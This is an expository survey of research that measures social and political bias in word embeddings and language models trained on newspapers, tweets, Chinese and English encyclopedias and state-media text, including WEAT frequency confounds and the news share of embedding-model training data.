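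This is good evidence that such scores can reflect something readers notice, but only in clear cases. The researchers picked sentences that the embedding model scored as strongly fearful or admiring, and did not test whether readers notice small differences in score. They also ran short of frightening sentences about Italians, so they used sentences about Spaniards with the nationality changed. The study's readers saw both halves of each link within about ten minutes, whereas newspaper readers would find them in separate articles, if they saw both at all.

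It is also unclear whether the result would hold for a group that many people already fear. The experiment is encouraging for the Dutch scores, but those came from a different language, different word lists and a one-sided test, so they still need to be tested separately.

### Moroccans and Belgians

In *Clouded reality*, Kroon, Trilling and colleagues compared a culturally close group, Belgians, with a distant one, Moroccans. They trained word2vec on 3,316,494 articles published between 2000 and 2015 in the five Dutch newspapers with the highest circulation. They then listed the 100 words closest to "Belgian" and "Belgians", and the 100 closest to "Moroccan" and "Moroccans", and judged which were negative.

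Of the words closest to Moroccans, 33 per cent were negative, including "brats", "bag thief", "street terrorists" and "pimp". None of the words closest to Belgians was negative. The word closest to Moroccans was "Turk", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, followed by the names of other minorities in the Netherlands.

The Belgian list is mostly other European nationalities and cycling words, including riders' names. Dutch newspapers evidently wrote about Belgians mainly as foreign sportspeople. The Moroccan list has "boys", "girls", "football supporters" and "neighbourhood fathers", which suggests the reports were about residents of Dutch towns. The two groups therefore differ in both their role in the news and their cultural distance from the Dutch. Surinamese people, another large minority in the Netherlands, would have made a closer comparison.

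The contrast between types of newspaper is easier to interpret because Kroon and colleagues trained both models with the same algorithm, on similar numbers of articles from the same years. One model used two popular papers and the other used three quality papers. In the popular papers, 40 per cent of the words closest to Moroccans were negative, compared with 13 per cent in the quality papers. For Belgians, both figures were zero. The text is the most likely reason for the large gap.

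The gap could arise because popular papers print more stories about street crime or because they describe the same crimes in rougher language. Some of the words closest to "Moroccans" are colloquial, such as *rotjochies* ("brats") and *crimineeltjes*, a diminutive of the Dutch word for criminals. A quality paper reporting the same arrest might write "suspects" instead, so fewer of these words would appear near "Moroccans".

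As a second check, Kroon and colleagues counted articles. Of the 3,362 that mentioned Moroccans, 19.2 per cent also contained at least one of 63 negative words, compared with 5.0 per cent of the 11,081 that mentioned Belgians. They had taken the 63 words from the lists of words closest to the two groups, but the Belgian lists had no negative words, so all 63 came from the Moroccan lists. The count confirms that these words appear in articles that mention Moroccans, but a list drawn up in advance would have been a fairer test of which group gets more negative coverage.

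Kroon and colleagues call the associations unwarranted, although they did not compare them with crime records. Even accurate crime reports would cause a problem, because the vector applies to the whole group. A program using these vectors would place "Moroccan" near "criminal" whether the text was about a thief or a dentist.

Studies of other countries have found similar results. Müller and colleagues report that, in news coverage more generally, groups from poorer and culturally more distant countries have stronger associations with negative attributes. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a model trained on Google News in which the word closest to "black male" was "assaulted". News reports often give the race of an unnamed suspect or victim, and journalists may use the phrase mainly in this way.

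Associations can also vary by topic. *The news in black and white* applied word2vec to articles about COVID-19 vaccination from 76 South African news sources. It found consistent racial bias in social and economic coverage, but weaker and mixed results for health, which it describes as "likely corpus-dependent". A single score for how a newspaper treats a group could hide this difference.

### Liberal and conservative news in the United States

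Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, trained separate models on articles from liberal, neutral and conservative outlets. They collected 520,798 articles published between 2010 and 2021 by 47 American online outlets, and used ratings from AllSides, a news aggregator, to classify 19 outlets as liberal, 10 as neutral and 18 as conservative.

Psychologists have found that conservatives report more prejudice against groups that challenge traditional values. Spliethöver and colleagues therefore treated conservative text as more likely to carry bias against women, African Americans and Muslims, although one passage of the paper gives the expected signs the other way round. They measured this with three WEAT tests, and tried four kinds of vector:

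- word2vec, trained from scratch on each camp's articles.
- Frequency-agnostic vectors, also trained from scratch. A second program tries to guess from a word's vector whether the word is rare, and training penalises vectors that make this easy.
- Fine-tuned BERT. The researchers continued BERT's training on each camp's articles, then gave it single words without a sentence.
- Averaged BERT. They left BERT unchanged, ran it on the sentences in which a word occurs in each camp's articles, and averaged the resulting vectors.

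Before looking at bias, they checked the vectors' quality with two standard lists of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Good vectors rank the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, which gives a high rank correlation. The table's second column shows the range of correlations over both lists and all three camps. The other columns show the WEAT effect size, for liberal text first and conservative text second. A positive value means bias against women, African-American names or Islam.

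| Vectors | Similarity tests | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.15 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.30 / −0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 1.17 / 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.44 |
| Averaged BERT | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

The word2vec vectors had a correlation near zero on the similarity tests, so they were no better than random numbers at identifying which words are alike. Their WEAT scores therefore mean very little, but someone who skipped the similarity tests could easily have concluded from the religion scores, for example, that liberal outlets are biased against Islam and conservative outlets against Christianity.

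Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the corpus was too small for word2vec. Small corpora do produce noisy results, as GloVe's on Simple Wikipedia showed, but size can't be the whole explanation. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained word2vec on about 101,000 articles from HuffPost and 81,000 from Breitbart. On the same two similarity tests, their vectors scored 0.65 and 0.71 for HuffPost, and 0.57 and 0.59 for Breitbart. The liberal and conservative camps both scored far worse, even though they had more articles (285,398 and 145,725).

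Spinde and colleagues went through the text ten times, compared with the other team's five, and ignored words that occurred fewer than 25 times. These differences might explain a modest gap, but are unlikely to explain a fall from about 0.6 to zero. A mistake in preparing the text or looking up the vectors seems more likely.

### Are the outlets alike, or does BERT hide the difference?

The averaged BERT vectors easily passed the similarity tests, but the liberal and conservative scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.04. Perhaps liberal and conservative outlets write about these groups in much the same way, since they cover many of the same events and may print some of the same agency reports. The method itself could also have produced the similarity.

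BERT had learned from thousands of books and Wikipedia before it processed any of these articles, and the averaging method did not retrain it. The liberal and conservative vectors therefore come from the same model, and only the sentences differ. Suppose, as a simplification, that nine-tenths of a word's association comes from BERT's earlier training and one-tenth from the sentences. A true difference of 0.40 between liberal and conservative text would then appear as 0.04. The high score on the similarity tests doesn't rule out this shrinkage, because BERT could also have learned which words are alike from its earlier training.

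The frequency-agnostic vectors had no earlier training. They did reasonably well on the similarity tests, and the gaps between the camps were again small, at 0.13 for gender, 0.10 for ethnicity and 0.02 for religion. This makes it less likely that BERT's earlier training masked a large difference. All three gaps are in the expected direction, but Spliethöver and colleagues report one score per model and no margin of error. In the *Times* experiment, training runs on the same text varied by about as much, so even the gap of 0.13 could be due to chance.

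Fine-tuned BERT had larger gaps, perhaps because fine-tuning on the articles changed the model itself. But conservative text scored higher only for gender, and lower for ethnicity and religion. The model's similarity scores were also mediocre, so these gaps are hard to trust.

Some evidence suggests that a BERT-based method can detect ethnic bias in news. *Contextualized word embeddings expose ethnic biases in news* (2024) applied word2vec and a BERT-based method to a large corpus of Dutch news. Both methods found ethnic bias, and it was stronger in the news corpus than in BERT itself. BERT's earlier training therefore doesn't hide all the bias in the articles, though it could still shrink the difference between two similar collections.

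The word lists may also have missed the difference. Spliethöver and colleagues point out that liberal outlets may write "immigrant" where conservative ones write "alien", and a list with only one of these words can't measure both kinds of outlet. Their labels are also rough, because every article got its outlet's current rating, whatever its topic and whether it appeared in 2010 or 2021.

Researchers could test whether averaged BERT detects differences between news sources by introducing a known difference, as the German study did with Italians. They could split one outlet's articles into two random halves and, in one half, rewrite a fixed share of the sentences about one group. If averaged BERT gave the two halves nearly the same score, we could conclude little from its result for liberal and conservative news. If it recovered the introduced difference, liberal and conservative news are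 probably alike on these tests.

### Politicians and loaded words

Outlets differ clearly in how they write about politicians. Researchers trained a separate word2vec model for each of 47 American outlets, using 27 million news and opinion articles from 1975 to 2019. These models did about as well on similarity tests as popular pre-trained word vectors. In each model, the researchers drew a direction from terms for one political side to terms for the other, such as "Democrats" and "Republicans", and checked which side positive and negative words were closer to.

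In right-leaning outlets, positive words were more closely associated with conservatives and Republicans, and negative words with liberals and Democrats. Left-leaning outlets showed the reverse, as did centrist outlets, though more weakly. The models' scores correlated at more than 0.7 with human ratings of the outlets' political bias. Static vectors can therefore detect differences between outlets, at least on a subject where the outlets openly disagree. It therefore seems even less likely that word2vec failed in the other study because of a general weakness in the method.

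Individual associations are harder to interpret. In one left-leaning outlet, "illegal" was associated more with conservatives. The outlet may have accused conservatives of breaking the law, or it may have quoted their complaints about illegal immigration. A correlation with human ratings also can't show which outlets are fair, because there is no agreed neutral account of politics to compare them with.

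Spinde and colleagues tried to use such differences to find slanted words automatically. They expected a loaded word to have different neighbours in HuffPost and Breitbart, and a neutral word to have similar ones. They mapped the HuffPost vectors onto the Breitbart vectors to make the two models comparable, then measured the cosine similarity between each word's two vectors.

The results did not support their hypothesis. The median similarity for the whole shared vocabulary was 0.56. It was slightly higher, at 0.60, for words that the researchers and four student volunteers had chosen as loaded, and only slightly lower, at 0.52, for 3,334 words from an existing list of biased terms.

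Of the 1,000 words that differed most between the outlets, 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. Spinde and colleagues judged that 172 of the remaining 554, or 31 per cent, could suggest bias. They did not report how many words with similar neighbours across the outlets could also suggest bias, so readers cannot tell whether 31 per cent is unusually high. There were probably so many names because the outlets wrote about different people, or about the same people in different stories.

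A loaded word can have similar neighbours in HuffPost and Breitbart, which would explain the result. Both could use "corrupt" near "officials", "scandal" and "bribes" but apply it to different politicians. The difference would then appear more in the politicians' vectors than in the vector for "corrupt". When a word did differ, it was sometimes only because it had a second meaning. "Nut" had food words as neighbours in HuffPost, and words such as "horrid" and "hater" in Breitbart.

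### Racial bias in tweets from American cities

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a serious problem with comparing corpora by WEAT. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained a common word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each. For each area, they measured how closely names common among Black and white Americans lay to pleasant and unpleasant words, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

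They compared the scores with five local measures of racial animus. Implicit bias is measured with the reaction-time test that inspired WEAT, and explicit bias with people's own reports of how warmly they feel towards each group. Two more measures come from surveys on racial resentment and affirmative action, and the last is residential segregation. The first row of the table gives the correlation with the WEAT score. The other rows give the standardised coefficient after adjusting for different controls, with significant results in bold. The standard controls include poverty, population, education and region.

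| Adjusted for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **0.23** | **0.23** | **−0.19** | **−0.23** | **−0.19** |
| Standard controls | **0.22** | **0.14** | **−0.10** | **−0.18** | **−0.12** |
| Black share of population | **0.12** | **0.16** | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

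All five correlations are significant, even with the standard controls. The correlations for implicit and explicit bias are in the direction one would expect if prejudiced areas produced prejudiced tweets. The other three are in the opposite direction. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias by the WEAT score.

Once van Loon and colleagues adjusted for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, none of the results was significant. Black names were rarer in tweets from places where fewer Black people lived, and the WEAT scores were higher where the names were rarer. The researchers conclude that the test was a noisy measure of the rarity of Black names. This would also explain the three reversed results, if resentment, opposition to affirmative action and segregation tend to be higher where more Black people live.

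The explanation is more convincing for some measures than for others. The coefficient for implicit bias shrank from 0.23 to 0.06, but the one for segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, the same value it had after the other adjustments. A non-significant coefficient also doesn't show that there is no association. Even so, a researcher who had looked only at implicit and explicit bias, with the standard controls, would have had good reason to believe that the test measured prejudice in the tweets.

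### How rare words end up near negative ones

This error comes from differences in word frequency. Negative words are on average rarer than positive ones, and embedding models tend to place words of similar frequency together, as Valentini and colleagues found even in text with the words in random order. A rare name can therefore end up nearer to unpleasant words even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about a person with that name.

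In this invented example, each vector has one number for frequency, one for tone and one for whether the word is a name. Real vectors don't separate these properties so neatly.

| Word | Frequency | Tone | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Rare name | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Pleasant word | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Unpleasant word | −3 | −4 | 0 |

Both names are neutral in tone, and every vector has a length of 5. The common name has a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36, with the pleasant word and −0.36 with the unpleasant one, so its association $s$ is 0.72. For the rare name the two cosines are reversed, and $s$ is −0.72. WEAT would show a strong bias against the rare name, all of it due to frequency, since all four cosines would be zero if the frequency numbers were zero.

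Tests that use names are particularly vulnerable to this, because names common in a minority are usually also rarer in the text. Van Loon and colleagues report that Wolfe and Caliskan had earlier found a high correlation between WEAT bias against such names and how often the names appeared. Frequency may therefore account for part of the racial bias that other researchers found in pretrained vectors.

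Word frequency is a less likely explanation for the Dutch results. The newspapers mentioned Belgians 45,931 times and Moroccans 28,066 times, so both words were frequent and the ratio was only about 1.6. A general pull towards rare words would also not explain why the words around "Moroccans" were so specifically about street crime. In the German experiment, the three sets mentioned Italians about the same number of times, so frequency can't explain why the sets' scores differed.

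### What to check before comparing two corpora

Before measuring bias, researchers should run a word-similarity test on the vectors from each corpus and count how often each group's name appears in each corpus. Van Loon and colleagues recommend adjusting for the relative frequency of the names or using frequency-agnostic vectors. The adjustment works with 214 metropolitan areas, but two newspapers are too few. With two corpora, researchers could instead delete random mentions of a name from the corpus that has more until the counts match, and then retrain.

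*A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* found that the names of native groups were closer to words for disgust than the names of non-native groups were. It also compared how often the two sets of names appeared and found that their frequencies were statistically similar. Before applying its disgust words to people, it tested them on fruits and causes of disease, where the right answer was obvious. A significance test can easily miss a real difference in frequency when the lists of names are short, so it is better to report the counts as well.

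Researchers can test this more directly by shuffling each corpus's words into random order, training new vectors and repeating the WEAT. Shuffling removes the associations between groups and other words but keeps each word's frequency. If the newspaper that scored higher for bias still scores higher after shuffling, at least part of the original gap comes from word frequency. Each version would again need several training runs.

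Researchers can also count sentences directly. If 10 per cent of the sentences that mention a group in one newspaper contain a crime word, and 5 per cent do in another, the first newspaper mentions crime twice as often when it writes about that group. These percentages don't depend on how often the newspapers mention the group, although they are imprecise for a group that rarely appears. This count would miss indirect associations, like the one between Italians and fear in the German experiment, but a reader can check it against the articles.

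## Two Chinese encyclopedias with different editorial rules

It is hard to say why vectors from a newspaper and a collection of tweets differ, because the two sources differ in so many ways. Two encyclopedias in the same language have much more in common. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares vectors from Chinese-language Wikipedia with vectors from Baidu Baike, a similar online encyclopedia that is owned by the Chinese search company Baidu and must follow Chinese censorship rules.

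Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous, while Baidu Baike reviews each edit before publishing it and requires editors to register under their real names. For sensitive pages, such as those on national leaders and the military, Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources, including the news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*. It has no page on some subjects, including the "June 4th Incident", the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry for Wu'erkaixi, a leader of those protests, the site automatically returned an error.

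The missing pages are a form of selection. The rule about sources probably affects framing too, because editors who rely on *People's Daily* are likely to repeat some of its wording.

The Chinese government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia intermittently from 2001 and completely from May 2015. After a block in 2005, even people outside mainland China contributed less because they had fewer readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia, and developers of Chinese language models increasingly used Baidu Baike as training text.

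### Ten groups of political words

Yang and Roberts used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors that another team had trained separately on each encyclopedia. For comparison, they added vectors that the same team had trained on *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016.

The researchers tested ten groups of words. For most groups, three native speakers of Chinese first agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then took the 50 closest words from each encyclopedia's vectors and kept those that were synonyms or named a part of the same subject. They dropped "Japanese Diet", for example, because it belongs to one country's political system. This left them less room to pick words that suited their hypothesis. For historical events and for people the Party denounces, they used names.

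The researchers measured each word against two lists. The first has 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for chaos and decline, because Party propaganda presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The second comes from a Chinese sentiment dictionary and contains positive and negative words of all kinds. Before measuring, they centred and rescaled each set of vectors to make the cosines comparable, and removed words that were missing from either set.

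The usual WEAT compares two groups of words within one model. Yang and Roberts compared the same words in two models:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_x s_{\text{Baidu}}(x)-\operatorname{mean}_x s_{\text{Wikipedia}}(x)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}\,s}$$

Here $s(x)$ is WEAT's association score for a single word, which is its average similarity to the positive words minus its average similarity to the negative ones. A negative $d$ means that a group has less favourable associations on Baidu Baike than on Wikipedia, though those associations may still be positive. If "democracy" scored 0.10 on Wikipedia and 0.05 on Baidu Baike, $d$ would be negative even though the word was closer to the positive words than to the negative ones in both.

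The next table also compares *People's Daily* with Wikipedia. Bold marks a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less in the expected direction.

| Word group | Expected sign | Baidu Baike, stability vs chaos | Baidu Baike, positive vs negative | *People's Daily*, stability vs chaos | *People's Daily*, positive vs negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | **−0.62** | 0.06 | −0.29 | **−0.51** |
| Democracy | − | **−0.50** | **−0.56** | −0.40 | **−0.97** |
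| Elections | − | −0.27 | **−0.33** | **−0.43** | **−0.91** |
| Protests and petitions | − | **−0.66** | −0.09 | **−0.81** | −0.10 |
| People the Party denounces | − | **−0.91** | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Social control | + | **0.70** | **0.68** | **0.82** | **0.58** |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | **0.73** | 0.31 | **0.84** |
| The Communist Party | + | **1.05** | **1.39** | **1.39** | **1.22** |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | **0.27** | 0.29 | **0.22** |
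| Leaders the Party praises | + | **0.59** | **1.17** | **1.51** | **1.29** |

For Baidu Baike, 18 of the 20 differences have the expected sign and 14 are significant. The differences for democracy, social control, the Party and its leaders are significant on both lists. Freedom and protest words lean more towards chaos and decline on Baidu Baike, but hardly more towards negative words in general. This is the pattern to expect if the text followed a specific propaganda message about disorder.

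The clearest exception is the people the Party denounces. On the general list, they have more favourable associations on Baidu Baike than on Wikipedia, with a p-value of 0.99, so a test in the opposite direction would have been significant. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to have strong associations. They counted the pages that link to each of 18 such people and found more on Wikipedia for two-thirds of them, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Censors who remove a dissident from an encyclopedia may therefore weaken the name's associations rather than make them hostile.

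The group is also mixed. It includes the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the Hong Kong activist Joshua Wong, but also Lin Biao and the Gang of Four, whom official histories of the Mao era discuss and condemn. The historical events also vary, from the Long March, which the Party celebrates, to the Cultural Revolution, which it later repudiated. A small average difference for that group is not surprising.

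Word frequency could explain part of these results, as it did for the names in tweets, since Party leaders' names may well be relatively more common on Baidu Baike. Yang and Roberts did not adjust for frequency. This is less of a concern for ordinary words such as "democracy" and "election" than for the names.

### The same headlines, classified with different vectors

To find out whether these differences affect a working system, Yang and Roberts built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. The experiment had five steps:

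1. Draw 5,000 headlines at random from a Chinese news platform, and have two native speakers label each one as positive, negative or neutral.
2. Split each headline into words and average their vectors, once with the Baidu Baike vectors and once with the Wikipedia vectors.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on each version, with identical labels. The main analysis used only the 1,861 positive and 781 negative headlines.
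4. Collect more than 12,000 other headlines from Google News that contain the political words, and label them by the same rules.
5. Run both classifiers on these headlines and compare their errors within each word group.

The researchers repeated this with three kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, a support vector machine (SVM) and TextCNN, a small neural network. The choice of vectors hardly changed overall accuracy. TextCNN labelled 82.8 per cent of the test headlines correctly with the Baidu Baike vectors and 81.6 per cent with the Wikipedia vectors, and the gap was smaller for the other two classifiers.

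Two equally accurate classifiers can err in different directions. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines about elections are positive and 50 are negative. One classifier mislabels 15 positive headlines and 5 negative ones, and another mislabels 10 of each. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but the first labels 40 headlines positive and the second labels 50.

Yang and Roberts therefore estimated the average difference between the labels from the two versions. Negative values in the table mean the classifier with Baidu Baike vectors gave less favourable labels. Bold again marks a p-value of 0.05 or less, whether the difference is positive or negative.

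| Word group | Naive Bayes | SVM | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | **−0.13** | **−0.06** | **−0.04** |
| Democracy | **−0.08** | **−0.05** | −0.04 |
| Elections | **−0.11** | **−0.06** | −0.02 |
| Protests and petitions | **−0.13** | **−0.07** | **−0.05** |
| People the Party denounces | **−0.04** | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Social control | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Surveillance | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
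| The Communist Party | 0.03 | 0.01 | **0.03** |
| Historical events | **−0.04** | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Leaders the Party praises | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.06** |

The −0.13 for freedom means that the Baidu Baike version labeled 13 fewer headlines in every hundred as positive if positive and negative labels count as 1 and 0, or six or seven fewer if they count as 1 and −1.

One of the headlines was "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does", about Taiwan's president at the time. The human coders and the naive Bayes classifier with Wikipedia vectors labelled it positive, but the version with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version made mistakes in the other direction, such as giving a positive label to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, when the coders and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative.

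Since the labels and the classifier were the same, the vectors must have caused the difference. The experiment shows that an association in an encyclopedia can carry over into a system that someone might use to sort news. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the association.

The differences in the vectors poorly predict the size of the effect on the labels. The Communist Party had one of the largest effect sizes in the vectors, but the classifiers' labels for headlines about it differed by at most 0.03. TextCNN, the most accurate classifier, had the smallest differences for the four groups about democratic rights. When the researchers included neutral headlines, TextCNN had no significant difference for any of these four groups, while the advantage for Party leaders rose to 0.08. The favourable treatment of leaders is therefore the experiment's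 most robust result.

### How much of the difference is censorship?

The classifier experiment shows that the vectors matter, but it can't show why the two encyclopedias produced different ones. Yang and Roberts write that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the encyclopedias. They consider Chinese-language Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike.

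The difference in size probably does not explain the overall pattern. A larger corpus can make associations sharper, but it would probably not make those of democracy less favourable and those of the Communist Party more favourable. The mix of subjects could matter for some word groups. The surveillance words include "surveillance equipment" and "reconnaissance satellite", so an encyclopedia with many entries on technology might score higher for non-political reasons.

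*People's Daily* is a newspaper, but 17 of its 20 differences from Wikipedia have the same sign as Baidu Baike's. Genre therefore seems to matter less here than what the two Chinese sources have in common. Both are under state control, but their writers also mostly live in mainland China, and Baidu Baike's editors have to cite official media on sensitive subjects.

The difference in who writes the entries is the hardest to rule out. Because China blocks Wikipedia, relatively few people in the mainland can edit it, so its entries on Hong Kong or Taiwan come largely from people who live elsewhere. They might describe a protest differently from an editor in Beijing even if no censor read either text. Censorship is partly responsible for this difference too, because the government decides who can reach Wikipedia and what people in China read before they write. The results are good evidence that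 China's system of information control as a whole affects the vectors, but much weaker evidence about the effect of Baidu Baike's review of edits.

Researchers could separate some of these influences by retraining. They could estimate the effect of the missing pages by deleting from Wikipedia every article on a subject that Baidu Baike leaves out and seeing how much of the gap closes. They could also train on matched pairs of entries about the same subjects, with equal numbers of words, to measure the effect of wording. To isolate the reviewers' effect, they would also need the edits that Baidu Baike rejected.

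### English-language wikis with political leanings

*Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings* (Knoche, Popović and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar comparison of three English-language encyclopedias without a state censor: Wikipedia, Conservapedia and RationalWiki. An American conservative founded Conservapedia as an alternative to Wikipedia. RationalWiki began in 2007 after disputes between Conservapedia and some of its contributors, including a doctor who had tried to add evidence against a supposed link between abortion and breast cancer.

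Spliethöver and colleagues report that all three wikis had similar biases for gender, race and religion, but to varying degrees. Gender stereotypes were significant in all three and weakest in RationalWiki. Its liberal contributors may write about women differently, but the wiki is also small, with about 8,000 articles even in 2026, and small corpora tend to produce noisier associations. Its articles often describe beliefs in order to mock them, so the vocabulary of a stereotype appears in text written by people who reject it.

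This result is compatible with the Chinese one because Knoche and colleagues looked at the direction of an association within each wiki, whereas Yang and Roberts measured the difference between two encyclopedias. "Democracy" could lean towards stability in both Chinese encyclopedias, but less so in Baidu Baike.

Grokipedia is a newer encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, instead of by human editors. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. It particularly favoured economically right-wing politicians and was harsher on socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example of framing. Both encyclopedias report that the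 governor of Ohio signed a law against most abortions, but Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". These studies compared the articles but did not train vectors on them.

### State media in the training text of language models

Developers of language models collect text from the whole web, so state media can reach a model even if no one chooses a censored encyclopedia. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Chinese. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the 189.5 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public training collection.

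The project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports 3.1 million documents that matched state articles, or 1.64 per cent of the documents. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article. There were 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, and 16 times as many as documents from Baidu. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

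Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, instead identified state media by web address in FineWeb, another large training collection, and found that it made up only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages. The difference in method explains much of the gap between the two figures. Only 12 per cent of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news sites, and 12 per cent of 1.64 per cent is about 0.2 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, because the collections and definitions differ, but most of the state's wording evidently spreads through copies on other websites.

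State media can be a much larger share of the text in languages with few web pages. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, but government-controlled outlets produced more than half of the state media pages in both languages.

In English, state media fell from 0.36 per cent of all pages in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025, but within that share the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The sharp rise after late 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets stopped web crawlers from copying their pages. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but the 2022 classifications also give a large rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. Publishers who wanted to protect their work changed which news was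 available to models, probably without intending to favour state media.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by continuing the training of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a random sample of other web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news did so most. Because the two sets of news covered similar topics and dates, this suggests that the difference between their effects comes more from wording than from the choice of subjects.

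At the end of the experiment, each model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

Companies don't publish enough about their training to repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked such models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, so the model's Chinese answers were not more positive about everything. Across 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of its language, the models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This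 is a correlation, and people in those countries may also write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media.

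## News text in current embedding and language models

Most of the vectors described so far came from a single kind of text, such as one newspaper's archive or a collection of tweets. Developers of current models mix news with many other sources. Nguyen and colleagues observe that embeddings used to be a research product in their own right and have become a standard component of larger language models.

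A current text-embedding model usually starts as a language model. Its training data can include news first as web text, and later as pairs of headlines and articles used to train it to recognize related passages.

### From web pages to headline-article pairs

In pretraining, a BERT-type model learns to fill in words hidden in a text, and the method is the same for news reports as for any other text. Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025), in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, hid 30 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) when they trained the language model behind Nomic Embed v2.

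The amount of news in a model's training text depends on the sources. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia articles, which contained hardly any news. Its multilingual successor, XLM-RoBERTa, learned from CC100, a collection of text in 100 languages taken from Common Crawl, which includes news sites. The exact share of news is hard to establish because pages in a web crawl aren't labeled as news or other text.

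The next stage is contrastive pretraining, which uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a post and a comment, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, or a headline and its article. Developers can collect huge numbers of these pairs without paying anyone to label them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, used all four kinds to train Microsoft's E5 model. One of their news pairs matches a headline about an operating loss at LG Display, a South Korean screen maker, with the Reuters report, which opens with the same loss. After this stage, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as search queries and the passages that answer them.

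### How much of the pair data is news

The E5 paper lists how many pairs came from each source. *Towards General Text Embeddings with Multi-stage Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does the same for Alibaba's GTE model, as does *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) for a later, multilingual version of E5.

| Model | Text pairs | News pairs | News share | Largest source |
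|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | about 270 million | 3 million | 1.1% | Scientific papers, 90 million |
| GTE | 788 million | 3 million | 0.4% | Social media, 327 million |
| Multilingual E5 | about 1 billion | 160 million | 16% | News, web pages, Reddit and translations, 160 million each |

News makes up a tiny part of the training text for the two English models and a large part for the multilingual one. This is probably because Reddit and scientific papers are mostly in English, while newspapers in almost every language print a headline above each article.

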